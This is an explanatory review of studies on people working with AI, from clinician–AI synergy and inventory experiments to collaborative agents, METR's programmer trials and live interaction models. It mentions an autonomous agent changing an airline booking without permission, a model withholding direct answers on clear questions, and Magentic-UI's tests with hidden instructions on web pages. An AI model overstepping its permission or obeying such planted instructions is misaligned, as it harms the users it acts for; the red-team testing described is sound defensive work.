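| Clinician with AI | 77% | 80% |
| Overruled the AI correctly | 202 | 954 |
| Overruled the AI wrongly | 238 | 251 |
| Switched to the AI's answer correctly | 46 | 827 |
| Switched to the AI's answer wrongly | 21 | 540 |
| Best possible choice between the two | 95% | 87% |

In the knee-scan study, the correlation between the radiologists' errors and the AI's works out at only about 0.04, so shared errors were not the problem, and the radiologists could in principle have done far better than the AI. The AI in that study was simulated, though, and a real one might have shared more of their errors. In the bowel study, which used a real AI tool, the correlation was about 0.36. This left less room for improvement, but the endoscopists achieved synergy because they were much better than the radiologists at choosing when to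 overrule the AI.

Campagner and colleagues' counts show that, in all four studies without synergy, clinicians wrongly kept their own answer about 6 to 11 times as often as they wrongly switched to the AI's. This suggests that they trusted the AI too little, perhaps because they had already committed to a diagnosis. That problem differs from the "dominance trap" Campagner and colleagues describe, in which a very accurate AI discourages people from correcting it.

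The clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI in the three studies with synergy and less accurate in the other four. This matches the 2024 meta-analysis. The largest gain, nine points, came from the smallest of the seven studies, where the clinicians were only one point ahead of the AI.

### A team that beat the better party

People sometimes achieve synergy with an AI even when it is slightly stronger than they are. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom experiment in which 69 participants managed a shop's stock. In each period they decided how much of a product to order, earned money for each item sold, and paid to store the rest. Deliveries could take time, and some never arrived.

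A standard formula recommended an order based on past demand. A language model could also use the product description and the date, so it might predict that swimwear would sell better in summer. Each participant was due to play three games, one under each arrangement in the table that involves a person. The scores measure profit, and higher is better.

| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
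| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |

People who received both kinds of advice and made the final decision did best. Baek and colleagues report a 10.2% gain over the better of the person and the model. They counted a person with the formula's advice as the person "alone", because using the formula is normal practice in the trade. An unaided person would probably have scored lower, so this choice does not make synergy easier to find.

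People improved on the model mainly by noticing things it had missed. They raised orders after sudden jumps in demand, and ordered fewer blazers in summer and more towards autumn. In one game, the formula still counted some lost orders as on their way. The model did not always detect this, and people corrected for it. The model was good at the same kind of reasoning, but its mistakes did not fully overlap with people's.

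Teams that instead guided the model every four periods scored about the same as the model alone, perhaps because people could not correct an order before it went out. Baek and colleagues caution that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance could change this result.

People using a model can average higher than both people alone and the model alone, even if no one beats the better of their own score and the model's. Suppose the model scores 50, half the people score 40 alone, and the other half score 60. The weaker half copy the model and get 50, while the stronger half ignore it and still get 60. The average with the model is then 55, compared with 50 for both the people alone and the model alone.

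Baek and colleagues therefore compared each team's score with the better of the model's score and the person's own. On this stricter measure, the average gain was clear in only one of the three games, and in another it was slightly negative. They could not observe the same person playing the same game both alone and with the model, but they could calculate the minimum share of people who gained. Suppose 70% of the better-of-the-two scores are 0.5 or less, but only 10% of the team scores are. Then at least 60% of people must have gone from 0.5 or less to above it, regardless of which scores belong to the same person.

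By this method, at least 30% to 60% of people benefited, depending on the game. The lower figures are less reliable than they look because each group had only about 20 people, and chance alone can produce a gap of 10 or 20 percentage points between groups that small. In the game where the average gain was negative, other people must have lost about as much as those who benefited gained.

The experiment is still good evidence that synergy is possible with a language model on a task where people know useful things the model may overlook, but it doesn't show that the gain is worth having. Ferrario and colleagues point out that the usual definition of synergy ignores the size of an improvement and what it costs. A shop with three products can have someone review every order, but a chain with 50,000 products would have to choose which orders to have reviewed.

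### Too little chance to learn

Participants in the inventory game saw how much sold after each order, so they could tell whether overruling the model had been a good idea. Most experiments on AI advice don't provide this kind of feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study lasted one session and had about 30 trials, with no practice. Only ten of the papers included feedback on whether an answer was right.

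The average g against the better party was 0.12 where people got feedback and −0.17 where they did not. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a g of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the explanations are. This could help explain why explanations made no difference on average in the 2024 analysis, since most of the people who received them had no way to check.

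The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 effects, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have had easier tasks or better AI. In three studies with detailed records, people learned to follow a more accurate AI, but only if they had useful signals to learn from.

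Thirty trials may also be too few even with feedback. If a person and an AI are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about ten of 30 questions. If the AI is unreliable on one type of question that makes up a fifth of the total, the person will see only about two disagreements of that type, which is too few to learn much from. Engelbart expected the benefits of a tool to appear only after people had changed how they worked, and hardly any of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

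People who use an AI at work have years to learn when to rely on it, rather than the single afternoon of an experiment, but they may get no better feedback. A stock manager sees the sales figures within days, but a radiologist who overrules an AI and sends a patient home may never hear whether she was right. If the hospital eventually learns the correct diagnoses, it could use them to tell its radiologists which kinds of scan to leave to the AI, something they could not easily discover for themselves.

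## Language-model agents that consult their users

An agent built on a language model can involve its user before it does the work, by asking what she wants or showing her a plan, instead of leaving her to accept or overrule a finished answer. Chatbots have tended not to consult users first, partly because of how companies train them.

Preference training usually scores each reply separately. Suppose an office manager asks a chatbot for a page about her company's move, wanting a friendly note that tells staff when to pack and where to park. The chatbot immediately writes 400 polished words for clients, and she has to correct it twice. If it had first asked who would read the page, its first draft could have been nearly right. But a rater who sees only the first reply will probably prefer a polished page to a question, so training on such ratings teaches the model to guess instead of asking.

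### Scoring the conversation that follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score a reply by what happens after it. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes several possible replies to a conversation so far.
2. A second language model plays the user. It has a goal that the first model cannot see, such as a particular finished article, and the two continue the conversation for a few turns after each reply.
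3. A formula scores each simulated conversation, and the average over several conversations becomes the reward for the reply that started them.
4. Training makes replies with high rewards more likely.

The formula is:

score = S − min(λn, 1) + E

S measures how close the result is to the user's goal, n is the number of tokens in the conversation, and λ sets how heavily length is penalised, up to a maximum penalty of 1. E is a score from 0 to 1 that another language model gives for qualities such as engagement.

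Suppose λ is 0.0002. If the chatbot drafts the office manager's page straight away, the conversation runs to 2,500 tokens, S is 0.8 and E is 0.5, so the score is 0.8. If it asks first, the conversation takes 1,000 tokens, S is 0.9 and E is 0.7, so the score is 1.4. Asking now scores higher than drafting straight away. If the manager had described her readers in her first message, a question would only have made the conversation longer, and drafting straight away would have scored higher under the same formula.

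Wu and colleagues show the difference with a request for a program that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote a program that also converted the text to lower case and deleted common words, which the user had not asked for. A language-model judge that rated only the immediate reply scored this program above a question about the user's requirements. The order reversed when the rating took the next two or three turns into account.

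They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, and compared it with the original model, both with and without instructions to ask questions. The table gives the results for the trained version that produced their headline figures. All of these tests used simulated users.

| Task and measure | Original model | Instructed to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
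| Documents: similarity to the target article, out of 100 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: programs that pass the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Mathematics: tokens per conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the model with instructions. The absolute gains are two to four points, and CollabLLM still fails five in six mathematics problems. But it gets its better results in shorter conversations, so the extra questions seem to save more conversation than they add.

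CollabLLM is less good at distinguishing requests that need clarification from those that don't. In a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But it also failed to give a direct answer to 28% of clear questions, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. At these rates, if one request in five is ambiguous, CollabLLM will ask about 11 useful questions and 22 needless ones per 100 requests.

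In the study with people, 201 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original model. People took longest with the model instructed to ask questions, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM also sometimes asked people to repeat themselves.

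These results are encouraging, but participants graded their own documents. The study also required at least eight turns of conversation, which favours a model trained for long conversations over one that could finish in two turns. Nobody wrote without an assistant, so the study compares assistants with each other and doesn't show whether people do better with one than without.

### Working in the same document

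CollabLLM's users can only talk to it. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) let the person and the agent both edit a shared workspace, such as a travel plan or a data notebook. Neither has to wait for a turn. The software notifies the agent when the workspace changes, when a message arrives, or when nothing has happened for a while, and the agent can then edit, send a message or keep waiting. (Real-time audio and video models take this further by dropping the separate messages.)

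Shao and colleagues compared fully autonomous agents with collaborative ones on three tasks: planning trips, writing the related-research section of a paper, and analysing tables of data. The most successful collaborative agents first decided whether to act, speak or wait, then chose exactly what to do. With simulated users and a limit of 30 steps, these agents generally produced better work than the autonomous ones when they finished, but they often completed fewer tasks. The last column of the table multiplies the completion rate by the quality of the finished work, so an unfinished task scores zero.

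| Trip-planning agent | Finished | Quality if finished | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, autonomous | 87% | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, collaborative | 74% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, autonomous | 99% | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, collaborative | 94% | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Collaboration helped the Claude agent overall but not the GPT-4o agent. In many of the failures, agents ignored messages, asked again for information they already had, or repeated or omitted actions.

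When real people worked with the same GPT-4o agent, in 150 sessions with 99 participants, every team finished the task. Participants preferred the joint result to what an autonomous agent had produced from the opening request in 86% of trip-planning sessions, 74% of data-analysis sessions and 66% of related-research sessions. These figures are probably inflated, because participants had helped to make one of the two results. Someone who has spent half an hour explaining what she wants should also get a better trip plan than an agent would produce from one sentence. The comparison therefore shows that her contribution mattered, but not whether it was worth her time.

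The quality of the collaboration was more mixed. Shao and colleagues found communication failures, such as agents continuing to work without saying what they were doing, in 65% of the sessions with people. They found failures to keep track of the situation in 40%. Satisfaction averaged 4.1 out of 5 for data analysis, where the agent did most of the coding and people proposed further questions. It averaged 3.1 for the related-research task, where many participants were experts with firm views on how to arrange the papers and had to direct the agent step by step.

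Removing enforced turns seems to help. When professionals tried the trip-planning task with and without them, 70% preferred the version without them, and satisfaction rose from 3.55 to 3.95. Task results were only slightly better. Between 21% and 32% of people's actions were direct changes to the shared workspace instead of messages.

### Plans, handovers and approvals

Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, writes code and handles files, has more specific rules for when to involve the user. The agent first writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit and must accept before the agent carries it out (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). While the agent works, the user can take over its browser at any moment and then hand it back. The agent may ask the user for help, but its instructions are to try everything else first.

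A separate check covers risky actions. Developers label each kind of action as never, possibly or always irreversible. Scrolling a page goes ahead automatically, and uploading a file always needs the user's approval. Clicking a button might open a menu or make a purchase, so a language model decides whether each click needs approval. Most interruptions therefore come before actions that would be hard to undo, though this depends on the language model recognising which clicks are risky.

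Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI with and without a simulated user it could ask for help, on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, calculations and reading files. Working alone, Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly. With a simulated user who had extra information about each question, it answered 51.9% correctly, although it asked for help on only 10% of the questions. With a simulated user who had no extra information but ran on a stronger model, it answered 42.6% correctly.

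It is doubtful that these gains are a lower bound on what people could add, though Mozannar and colleagues call them one because a real user can step in at any time. The simulated user's extra information was a human-written plan for solving the question, which often contained the answer. The simulated user was told not to reveal the answer, but did so in 6% of the cases where the agent gave a final answer. It also answered the question itself whenever the agent gave no answer, which happened in 18% of tasks. Some of the 22-point gain therefore came from replacing the agent, and few real users have a written solution.

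Twelve people also tried Magentic-UI for an hour. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Most found it easy to use, but only five of the 12 agreed that they would like to use it frequently. They liked editing the plan, often to add preferences the agent could not have guessed. Many complained about delays, and half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket.

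People did not always check the agent's work when given the chance. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it". Another saw that it had found five recipes out of six and decided that was enough. Accepting an incomplete result may be sensible for recipes, but Bainbridge's plant operators had the same difficulty supervising a system that usually works.

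Mozannar and colleagues also devised 24 attacks, including web pages with hidden instructions for the agent and fake browser updates. None succeeded against the default settings. Because the system's designers chose the attacks themselves, the result is less reassuring about new dangers than about familiar ones.

### What simulated users can show

CollabLLM's benchmark gains, Collaborative Gym's completion rates and Magentic-UI's improvement on GAIA were all measured with simulated users, which can differ from real users in ways that change the results.

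*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. Those that rated the agents often gave higher ratings than people did. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate could change by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

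Collaborative Gym gives some support to the simulations. The kinds of failure that were common with simulated users were mostly common with real people too, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But the simulation underestimated how often people would recover from these failures. It predicted many unfinished tasks, while the real teams finished all of theirs.

In training, these differences can teach the agent the wrong habits. A simulated user who always answers clearly makes questions look more useful than they are with busy or confused people. One who volunteers everything at the start makes questions look less useful, because little remains to ask. The agent may learn to suit its simulated partner, much as self-play agents in Hanabi learned codes that nobody else understood. *UserProxyBench* (2026) warns that the agent's reward may barely reveal such faults, since an agent may complete a task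 only because the simulated user revealed something the agent should have had to ask for.

Checks on simulated users can also miss faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated user was deliberately made to give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of the three sets of checks tried in the study detected it.

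### METR's trials with programmers

Tests with people can also mislead if they rely on what people say about the help they received. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) ran a randomised trial with 16 programmers working on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can inspect). The programmers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years. Each listed real tasks and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, mostly using the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet when AI was allowed.

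For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it, on average. After the study, they believed they had needed 80, but they had actually needed 119. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted 61 and 62 minutes, respectively.

The programmers could ignore the AI even when they were allowed to use it, so they were choosing a tool that, on average, slowed them down. Screen recordings showed that when they used it, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where they needed the least help and knew the most that the AI didn't. Some found working with AI less tiring, which could explain why they kept using it and perhaps why the work seemed to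 go faster.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings, such as new projects or unfamiliar code. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admitted holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large open-ended ones on which AI might have saved more time. The trial still shows that people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them, because it compared the same programmers' beliefs with their measured times.

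METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Its follow-up post (METR, 2026) reports that, when AI was allowed, the returning programmers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

The estimates have changed direction, and METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. But it considers its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of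 the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

Suppose a programmer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of her time overall. If she withholds from the trial half of the tasks that AI speeds up, only a third of the remaining tasks benefit, and the measured saving falls to 17%. METR therefore thinks its new estimates are probably too low.

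Working time has also become harder to define. Some programmers started an agent on one task and moved to another while it worked, so they struggled to report how long the first had taken. They also produced different amounts of documentation and testing with AI than without it. A programmer who delegates four tasks at once may finish more in a day even if each task takes longer, and a trial that times single tasks would not measure that gain.

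METR's proposed remedies include running shorter, better-paid experiments and giving everyone the same fixed task, which it did in its later comparison of two Anthropic models. It has also surveyed programmers, but METR (2026) calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence because people have trouble answering complex questions about quantities. In the first trial, for example, participants' estimates were off by 39 percentage points.

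### Consulting or delegating with current models

Today's agents are good enough to make delegation attractive, and some programmers run several at once. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether consulting a person still improves the result by giving five language models the same tasks at different levels of human involvement. Agents working as equal partners with a person completed up to 65.4% of the tasks they had failed alone. Giving the person more control brought smaller further gains and sometimes worsened the results.

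One task was to move an airline booking to the cheapest economy flights on the following day. The autonomous agent kept the original business-class cabin and changed the booking without permission. When the agent worked as an equal partner, it asked about the cabin and got it right. When the person led, the agent also succeeded but needed 50% more turns.

In these tests, a language model played the user and held information that the agent could get only by asking. An agent working alone would therefore fail some of the tasks unless it guessed well. Many real requests also leave out needed information, but asking would help less when users explain themselves fully at the start.

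Another option is for the agent to consult the user first and then work alone. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent questions a simulated client, then writes the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, passed every test on 67% of the tasks, and the weakest of the nine models did so on 39%.

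In a separate test, each model had to explain what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%, so it sometimes failed to build what it had understood. Models that scored higher on this test also delivered more working software, with a correlation of 0.89. But strong models are probably better at both, so the correlation doesn't show how much good questions contribute.

The records of the original jobs also suggest that asking every question at the start has limits. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from the client's opening request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later. SWE-Clar's simulated client has all the requirements from the beginning, but a real client may discover some only after seeing part of the software.

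By default, current agents vary widely in how often they ask their users questions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions for managing software systems. Anthropic's small model Haiku asked the user in about 40% of runs, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in under 2%. The surrounding software also mattered. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs inside OpenAI's own coding program but in 10.5% inside another, OpenCode. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's program makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit way to do so. If so, designers could get some agents to ask more often without retraining them.

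Asking more questions helps only if they are the right questions. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to judge when to ask, found that methods that asked about equally often could differ substantially in how often they asked at the right time. *CONTRA* (2026) selects questions for coding agents by writing programs for the different answers a user might give. If the programs behave differently, the question may be worth asking. This applies the reasoning behind Horvitz's ask-or-act calculation, that a question isn't worth an interruption if the answer would change nothing. The user must also be able to answer, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that answerable questions tend to be about observable behaviour rather than the software's internal state.

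Studies with people suggest that an agent can take over organising the work and still consult its user. In *Human Tool* (2026), the agent led the work and asked the person for particular judgements. On a creative task, this raised the average quality mark from 59 to 68 out of 100 and reduced people's mental effort. A language model gave those marks, but human judges also favoured the results. Participants found the arrangement more like working with a partner, though Shneiderman would presumably dislike a design that treats the person as the tool.

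In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Deja and colleagues (2026) had 73 people manage a website's content through ordinary menus, an AI agent or both. The researchers concluded that the agent's main benefit may be saving effort rather than time. About half of the variation in how much people used the agent came from differences between individuals, so a single level of consultation is unlikely to suit everyone. People were about as willing to delegate riskier operations, such as deleting things, as safer ones. Designers therefore can't count on users to do the riskier steps themselves, and need checks like Magentic-UI's that ask for approval before irreversible actions.

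## Models built for live interaction

Magentic-UI's users can edit a plan or take over the browser, but the model still takes in nothing new while it writes its reply. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that Mira Murati and other former OpenAI researchers founded in February 2025, is trying to remove this limit. Its *Interaction Models*, published in May 2026, describes a model that listens, watches and speaks at the same time.

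### What a turn-based model misses

A typical chatbot waits until its user has finished typing or speaking, and it gets no new information while it answers unless someone interrupts it. A user who spots a misunderstanding in the first sentence has to wait for the rest of the answer or stop the model and start again. The lab compares this to settling a serious disagreement by email instead of in person. It also argues that people hold much of the knowledge a task needs and can't write it all down in advance.

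The lab believes AI companies have neglected the problem because they treat autonomous work as a model's most important ability. It quotes a competitor's model card (the document a company publishes about a new model), which reported that in interactive use "the benefits of the model were less clear". Some users found the model too slow, and long autonomous runs made better use of its coding ability.

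The lab concludes that the interface gives people no way to take part. A simpler explanation is that people gain little from a model they have to wait for, as METR's programmers found. The explanations could both be true, and a company with such results has an obvious reason to keep improving the autonomous runs.

Existing voice assistants seem more interactive than they are. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* explains that in systems such as OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, separate components process the incoming sound first. One of them, a voice activity detector, determines when the speaker has finished, and the language model receives the utterance only after that.

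If the detector waits for 0.3 seconds of silence, it will cut off people who pause to think. If it waits for a full second, every answer comes at least a second late. No setting works well for everyone, because the length of a silence doesn't show whether the speaker has finished. A detector that responds only to sound also can't help a programmer who asks to be told when she types a bug.

### Slices of 200 milliseconds

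The lab's model, TML-Interaction-Small, has no separate detector. It works in a continuous loop:

1. The user's device sends the server 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text.
2. The server adds this slice to a record of the session that stays in the processor's memory, so it doesn't have to set up the conversation again five times a second.
3. The model produces the next 200 milliseconds of output, which may be speech, text or silence.
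4. The output joins the same record, and the next slice of input follows.

The user experiences two streams at once, but the model processes a single sequence in which slices of input and output alternate. Silences and overlapping speech are part of that sequence. Because every slice covers the same amount of time, the sequence also shows how much time has passed. If someone asks for a reminder to breathe every four seconds, the model should speak once every 20 slices.

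Many models that handle sound and pictures first pass them through large, separately trained networks. To save time, the lab uses only small layers, trained together with the main network. The Decoder suggests this could make the model worse at recognising fine detail, such as text in an image.

A fifth of a second is too short for a web search or a long calculation. For these tasks, the interaction model sends the whole conversation to a slower background model, which can reason, search and use other software. Meanwhile, the interaction model keeps talking and listening, and brings in the results when they fit the conversation.

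Earlier models such as Moshi and Nemotron VoiceChat could already listen and speak at the same time without a turn detector, but they were built mainly for speed. The lab's advance is to do this with a much larger model that can pass difficult work to another model.

### One interruption, step by step

Suppose a woman asks for trains from Paris to Milan. The interaction model passes the request to the background model and describes the route while it waits. She interrupts to say, "Not before ten."

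The first slice contains only the start of a sound. It could be a cough or an encouraging "mm-hm", so the model keeps talking. The second slice shows that she is correcting something, and the model's next output is silence. She hesitates halfway through her sentence, but it is plainly unfinished, so the model stays silent. When she finishes, it says "after ten, then" and sends the background model the updated conversation. When the results arrive, she is asking about luggage, so the model answers that question before it tells her about the trains.

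Each step of this design depends on the model judging correctly. LookOut decided whether to step in once per email, while an interaction model makes that decision 18,000 times an hour. If it wrongly chose to speak in one of every 1,000 of those decisions, it would interrupt its user 18 times an hour. Horvitz let users set LookOut's thresholds, but people control this model mainly by telling it what they want, for example "interrupt when I say something wrong". According to *Built in conversational interactivity*, the lab has not disclosed its training data or methods, so outsiders can't tell how the model learned when an interruption is welcome.

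### The lab's test results

TML-Interaction-Small has 276 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 12 billion of them at a time. The table compares it with two rivals, each at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. The lab published all these figures, but it took some of the rivals' scores from the testing companies Scale AI and Artificial Analysis.

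| Test | Interaction model | GPT-Realtime-2, lowest / highest | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, lowest / highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before answering, in seconds | 0.40 | 1.18 / 1.63 | 0.57 / 0.94 |
| Handling interruptions and background speech (FD-bench v1.5) | 77.8 | 46.8 / 47.8 | 54.3 / 45.5 |
| Following instructions in spoken conversation (Audio MultiChallenge) | 43.4% | 37.6% / 48.5% | 26.8% / 36.1% |
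| Reasoning about spoken questions (BigBench Audio) | 75.7% | 71.8% / 96.6% | 71.3% / 96.6% |
| Questions about live video (QIVD) | 54.0% | 57.5% / 58.2% | 54.7% / 56.1% |

The interaction model's clearest advantage is in handling interruptions and background speech. FD-bench v1.5 tests whether a model responds properly when a user interrupts, murmurs agreement or talks to someone else, or when other people are speaking nearby. The interaction model is only 0.17 seconds faster than Gemini at Gemini's lowest setting, a smaller lead than it has over GPT-Realtime-2. It scores below both rivals on video questions, which fits The Decoder's worry about visual detail but could have other causes.

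With the background model, the score on spoken reasoning rises from 75.7% to 96.5%, about level with the best rivals. This shows that the division of labour can work, but not that users get both the high accuracy and the 0.40-second delay. The delay was measured in a different test, and a reply that fast may only be "let me check" rather than an answer.

The lab also tested abilities that turn-based systems lack. In one test, the model had to say "start" and "stop" as a person in a video began and finished an action. The score was the overlap between the model's interval and the correct one, divided by the total time the two covered. If the action lasted from second 10 to second 20 and the model marked it from 11 to 21, the overlap was 9 seconds out of 11, for a score of 0.82. In other tests, the model had to count exercises, or to correct speakers while they were still talking.

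The lab reports that no existing model could meaningfully do the video tasks, and that the rivals stayed silent or gave wrong answers. This is unsurprising, because those products speak only after someone has spoken to them. The tests show that the new model can do something different, but they don't measure how often people need it.

None of these tests measures whether people get more done. FD-bench v1.5 uses recorded audio, so the "user" can't become annoyed, adapt to the model or give up on it, as people did with their partners in Hanabi. Researchers could isolate the effect of live interaction by giving people a real task and comparing this model with a turn-based version, much as Shao and colleagues did with trip planning.

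The lab acknowledges that long sessions are difficult because audio and video quickly fill the model's context (the material it can take into account at once), and that a poor internet connection makes the experience much worse. The lab also expects interaction to improve as models grow, but it has yet to demonstrate this because its larger models are still too slow for live use.

Safety tests for live speech are also at an early stage. The lab trained the model to refuse harmful requests in natural spoken language and used automated attacks to make it more robust in long conversations. The model refused 99% of the harmful requests in a standard test, about as many as its rivals, but the test used text rather than speech.

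### Release and outside testing

In May the lab promised a limited research preview "in the coming months" and a wider release later in 2026. When it announced another model in July, it said only that it had "previewed" the interaction system, so the wider release had apparently not happened yet.

Outsiders therefore had little chance to check the results, and the only published scores seem to be Thinking Machines Lab's own. The lab did invite scrutiny in *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026), which offered grants of $100,000 for work that included independent evaluations of real-time interaction.

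Inkling, the July model, is not the promised release of the interaction model, though the two are easy to confuse. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) announced a model with 975 billion parameters and made its weights (the values of those parameters) public. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) offers a real-time voice and image demonstration, and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, has the same number of parameters as TML-Interaction-Small. But a voice demonstration doesn't need a model that listens while it speaks, and two models of the same size can have very different training.

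Even if the design works well, the lab may not keep its lead for long. Larger companies are also working to improve their voice models and could offer something similar, according to Semafor's *Thinking Machines previews ‘interaction models’*.

### Tinker

The lab's other route to human control is Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models whose weights are public. Customers choose the training material, and Tinker takes care of spreading the work across many processors. It uses a method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

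W′ = W + BA

W is a table of the model's weights, and B and A are two much smaller tables that multiply to give a correction of the same size as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Training so few numbers takes much less memory, and an organisation can keep several corrections for different jobs.

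Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, which builds forecasting systems, has used Tinker since its launch to train models specifically to predict events in politics and current affairs. Most earlier successful systems instead combined a general-purpose model with software that gathers relevant information.

Organisations can also run a tuned open-weight model on computers they control. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), this gives them more flexibility over hosting and cost than most closed models do. Axios adds that releasing Inkling's weights doesn't commit Thinking Machines to releasing those of its other models.

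Tinker lets an organisation decide what a model learns, but it doesn't make the model collaborative. A company could use it to train an agent that replaces its staff as easily as one that consults them. The teaching also happens before the model is used, unlike in Crayons, and the developers who do it may not be the people who will work with the model. An employee who notices a mistake may have to persuade another department to retrain it.

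### Models for groups

Another start-up, humans&, wants to build models that help groups of people coordinate. Its founders include Andi Peng, a former Anthropic researcher, and Noah Goodman, a psychologist and computer scientist at Stanford. It raised $480 million in January 2026, before it had released a product. The funding shows investor interest but is not evidence of how well such a model would work.

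Groups pose problems that an assistant for one person can avoid. CollabLLM's training compares the finished work with a single user's goal, but members of a committee may want different things. A model that helps them has to keep track of who knows what, decide what to pass on, and avoid favouring whoever talks most. It would also be harder to test, because each trial needs a group of people, and a group that agrees quickly may have made a bad decision.

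### What collaboration still requires

In an October 2026 essay, Unger and Narayanan, an economist and a computer scientist, argue that AI research gives too much weight to automation. They set out technical problems for a programme of collaboration, including how to make an agent's work legible, make agents fast enough for live use, and let people steer them continuously.

Unger and Narayanan call an agent legible, or "white-box", if it shows its sources, assumptions, methods, uncertainties and intermediate work. People could then change a step instead of only accepting or rejecting the result. The main obstacle is a shortage of training data that records intermediate work. A model trained on a thousand finished Renaissance paintings, without the sketches and revisions behind them, can produce a similar picture but can't take someone through the steps of painting one.

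Programming is an exception, because public code repositories record each change to software as it develops. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, in which AI produces finished programs directly in machine code. Programmers could run these programs but not easily read or alter them, and the AI would replace programmers instead of extending their abilities. Law, medicine and many sciences have no comparable public record of work in progress.

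Companies are now collecting such records, though often to automate the work. The same data could train autonomous or collaborative agents, so collecting more of it won't by itself produce collaborative ones. Showing people an agent's steps isn't enough either. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, including wrong ones. Designers would need to test whether people who can see and edit an agent's steps catch more of its mistakes.

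Unger and Narayanan compare today's agents to someone who leaves the room for 20 minutes whenever you ask a question. They want agents that are both thorough and quick, which requires more than a faster model. If an agent takes 60 seconds to do a task and spends 40 of them waiting for web pages and other software, doubling the model's speed saves only 10 seconds. The lab's background model lets the conversation continue, but the user still has to wait for the result.

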